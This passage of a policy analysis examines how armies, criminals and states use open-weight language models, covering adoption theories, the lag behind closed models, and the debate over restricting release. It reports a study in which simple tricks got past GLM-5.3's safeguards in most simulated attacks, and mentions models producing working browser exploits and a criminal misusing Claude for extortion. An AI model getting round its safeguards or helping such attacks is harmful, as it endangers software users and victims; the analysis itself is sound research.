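Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, dispute the idea that AI will narrow the gap between stronger and weaker militaries. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which keeps improving, has many different uses, and brings its full benefit only after people reorganize around it. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Industry got its first dynamos, or electric generators, in the 1870s, but manufacturing as a whole did not see the full benefit until the 1920s.

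Armed forces were slow as well. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a broad civilian industry with many trained engineers. They test this "industrial dependency hypothesis" by comparing Britain with Russia before the First World War. Russia's military promoted electricity energetically and built good electric mines, but the country had few electrical engineers and imported important components. In 1914, one of the two Russian armies at Tannenberg had 25 telephones. The Russians' poor communications exposed their marching orders, and Germany then defeated a Russian army and captured 100,000 men.

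Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the failure just as well. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have few non-military uses and so don't count as a general-purpose technology. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment, so poverty or conservative admirals can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is clever, but it covers only one pair of countries and one technology.

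Ding and Dafoe write that buying a single dynamo should not count as adopting electricity. Downloading Qwen presumably should not count as adopting AI either. On this view, many countries would experiment with free weights, but only a few would use them widely and effectively, and getting there would take a long time. If AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though Ding and Dafoe allow that newer technologies may spread faster.

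The comparison with electricity is imperfect because an army that has copied a model's weights keeps them even if trade is cut off. When war cut off Russia's imports, its industry could not make the missing equipment. An army with the weights can still lose access to new chips and to the next model.

### How the theories fit the cases

Horowitz's theory explains the low price of entry. A final training run like SALUTE's cost roughly $1,300 at late-2026 prices, and teams in several countries managed similar work. The pattern of use also fits the theory. CamoGPT, GenIAl.intradef and the PLA's hospital systems help people with paperwork they already do, whereas most projects for commanding drones or planning battles remain papers, patents or tenders. But a simpler explanation for this pattern is that current models are better at drafting documents than at commanding drones, and a person can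 check a draft before it does any harm.

The table's column on what users had to supply fits Ding and Dafoe's argument better. Even with free model weights, a team needed engineers, clean documents, chips and a network on which it was allowed to run the model. The systems in regular use come from the United States and France, which have plenty of all four, while China has a large industry of contractors to install DeepSeek. Every country in the table has a substantial technology industry.

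Ding and Dafoe's timetable looks doubtful, at least for basic access. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million users about nine months after launch. Those users work with closed models, however. Ding and Dafoe could also fairly answer that access to a chat window is only the start of adoption, as the first dynamo was for electricity.

The success of Russia's covert operators is consistent with the industrial dependency hypothesis, even though a server in a Moscow apartment hardly needs a national industry. Ding and Dafoe expect isolated successes of this kind. Like Russia's electric mines, CopyCop is a narrow use of a technology that a small group could master without the rest of the armed forces following.

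The theories differ most clearly on whether the gap between leading and lagging armies will narrow. Measuring how well several armies use language models over some years would settle the question, but nobody has published such a comparison. For now, Horowitz seems right about who can start a project, and Ding and Dafoe seem right about who can finish one.

China will be a test of Horowitz's theory. CSET found that the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. Horowitz expects armies to need people who understand both military operations and how the AI works. If he is right, this approach could go badly, because an army short of good officers may not have many such people.

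### How far open models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail closed ones. He takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and its predecessor had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

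Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and compares the gap in ability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag seems longer in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports Epoch AI's figure from October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

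Open models' lag of three to seven months behind closed ones matters less to an army than to a software company, because armies are slow to approve software. If an army needs a year to test a model and clear it for its networks, a closed model that was the best available when testing began will be a year behind the newest one when soldiers get it. An open model that started three months behind will be 15 months behind.

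| Time to approve a model | Closed model | Open model that starts 3 months behind | Open model that starts 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months behind | 9 | 13 |
| 12 months | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| 18 months | 18 | 21 | 25 |

When approval takes a year, it accounts for 63% to 80% of an open model's total delay. An army that cut approval to six months would save more time than it could by switching from an open model with a three-month lag to a closed one. If the army replaced its model only once a year, each figure in the middle row would grow by 12 months before the next model arrived.

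The same calculation applies to the United States and China. If the Pentagon and the PLA each took a year to approve a model, the Pentagon's closed models would arrive 12 months behind the best available and the PLA's Chinese open models 15 months behind. The PLA could match the Pentagon by approving models in nine months. A Pentagon office that insisted on an American open model would be about 18 months behind. These figures assume that open and closed models take equally long to approve, but open ones may take longer because no developer helps with the paperwork.

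Soldiers who need a model that runs on a laptop fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. A model that is a year and a half old may still be adequate for tasks such as looking up a torque value.

A few months can matter much more in hacking, where defenders and attackers race to find the same flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that can build complete attacks on software. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important programs. An open model with similar abilities came out about five months after Anthropic's announcement.

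### Criminals and armed groups

Criminals have used open-weight models for several years, but nobody has a good count. The best-known early example is WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised in 2023 for writing fraudulent emails. According to the security firm SlashNext, it reportedly ran on GPT-J, a model published by the research group EleutherAI in 2021. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined later products with the same name and traced one to Mistral's open Mixtral and another to xAI's closed Grok. Their sellers apparently needed a model that would answer criminal requests, and they could get one whether or not its weights were public.

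The scale of criminal use is clearer for closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. No comparable figure exists for models that criminals run on their own computers.

With an open model, a small group could now attempt attacks on web browsers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that, in tests, the Chinese developer Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding such a flaw is only one step, because the attacker still has to get victims to visit a website that exploits it.

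Lambert also discusses the wave of serious software flaws that became public that month, which some people call "Black October", and mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI has since blamed the theft on North Korea, so it isn't an example of power passing from states to private groups, and Lambert doesn't link it to an open model.

There is even less evidence about armed groups. Supporters of the Islamic State have circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, but such videos depend on image and voice software, not an adapted language model. None of the cases in the table involves an insurgent or terrorist group, but this is only weak evidence that such groups don't adapt models, because use on their own computers is hard to detect. Still, the claim that open release shifts power from states to non-state groups currently rests mostly on tests of what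 models can do, with little documented harm that depended on having the weights.

### Whether states gain power over AI companies

Publishing a model's weights reduces the developer's control over how it is used. Meta banned military use of its models, but ChatBIT's makers and the US Army used them anyway. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a government might want models whose use the developer can't restrict.

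The Pentagon replaced Claude mainly with other closed models, so it benefited more from competition among OpenAI, Google and xAI than from open release. Reflection and Nvidia may strengthen the Pentagon's position in later negotiations, though there is no public sign of that yet.

Developers also lose some power to other companies, such as Palantir and the contractors that install DeepSeek for the PLA. The developers keep the important power to decide whether to publish the next model.

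### The American case for publishing weights

Supporters of open release in the United States argue that other countries will build on someone's models, so those models should be American. Clegg made this case for Meta in 2024, and the Trump administration made a similar one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Luong warns that American developers could otherwise lose the ability to set technical standards, even while their closed models stay ahead. There is some reason for concern, since 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base model, according to figures that Meinhardt and colleagues cite.

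The best reply is that users change base models easily, so a developer gains little lasting influence over them. AI Singapore has built on three model families, and the US Army's TRACLM has had five base models in five versions. An American model that becomes a global standard is also available to the PLA.

Supporters of open release can answer that the PLA already has good Chinese models, so withholding American ones would now mainly hurt allies. This argument is much stronger in 2026 than it was when ChatBIT's developers chose LLaMA.

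### The Chinese case

In August 2025, China's government made widespread adoption of AI across the economy the central aim of its "AI+" initiative. Open models suit this aim because they are cheap. Luong compares Kimi K2.5, which cost $1.20 per million tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored the same on one index but cost $4.81. Openness also lets Chinese developers build on one another's work, which helps when American export controls limit their supply of chips. Luong also expects factories and robots that run on these models to produce data for improving the next ones.

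That benefit probably doesn't extend to use abroad. When a South Korean firm runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba receives no data. China's rivals also get the model for free, as the developers of SALUTE and TRACLM did.

Luong does not settle whether China chose openness or was making the best of its shortage of chips. If the shortage led to the policy, China could change it once the shortage eases or a model becomes too useful to give away. Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that government support will continue.

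### The AI Now Institute's warning

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects to military use of commercial models, whether open or closed. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate has focused on whether models might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and neglected what armed forces already do with AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. Commercial models learn from huge amounts of text that include personal information, which an army could use to find or target people. Attackers can also tamper with that text before anyone trains on it. The paper concludes that military systems and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

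Armed forces could reply that they have no realistic alternative. Few could afford to develop a leading model, so a strict separation would leave most with much weaker models or none, and a weaker model might make worse mistakes. This reply is convincing for maintenance manuals but much less so for targeting, where an army can decide not to use a language model at all. Open release also makes the personal data problem harder to fix, because nobody can remove a person's details from copies already on military networks.

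### The case for restricting release

Most calls for restriction now concern hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. Anthropic competes with open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the US government's testing centre had also published a warning about GLM-5.3's hacking skills.

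Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. Lambert goes further, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence of serious harm. After Black October, he still held most of this view but admitted he was nervous. He also thought "fine" might understate the expense and hard work of securing so much software.

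It may also be too late for restrictions to keep these skills from attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, and want organisations to prepare. This is persuasive about models that are already public, but governments still have reason to pay attention to the next one, because each delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, as the early access to Mythos did.

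Restricting open release would hinder criminals more than armies. A criminal group can't train a leading model or sign a contract with Alibaba, so it depends on what developers publish. The PLA and the Pentagon can get models from their own countries' companies whatever the rules on publication are. Countries that can't build a leading model and may not be able to buy one on acceptable terms are the most likely to lose out.

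American rules alone would achieve little, because the strongest open models are Chinese. The United States would need China to hold back comparable models at about the same time. China's draft export controls would make that legally possible, but China wrote them to serve its own interests and has not offered to coordinate them with anyone.
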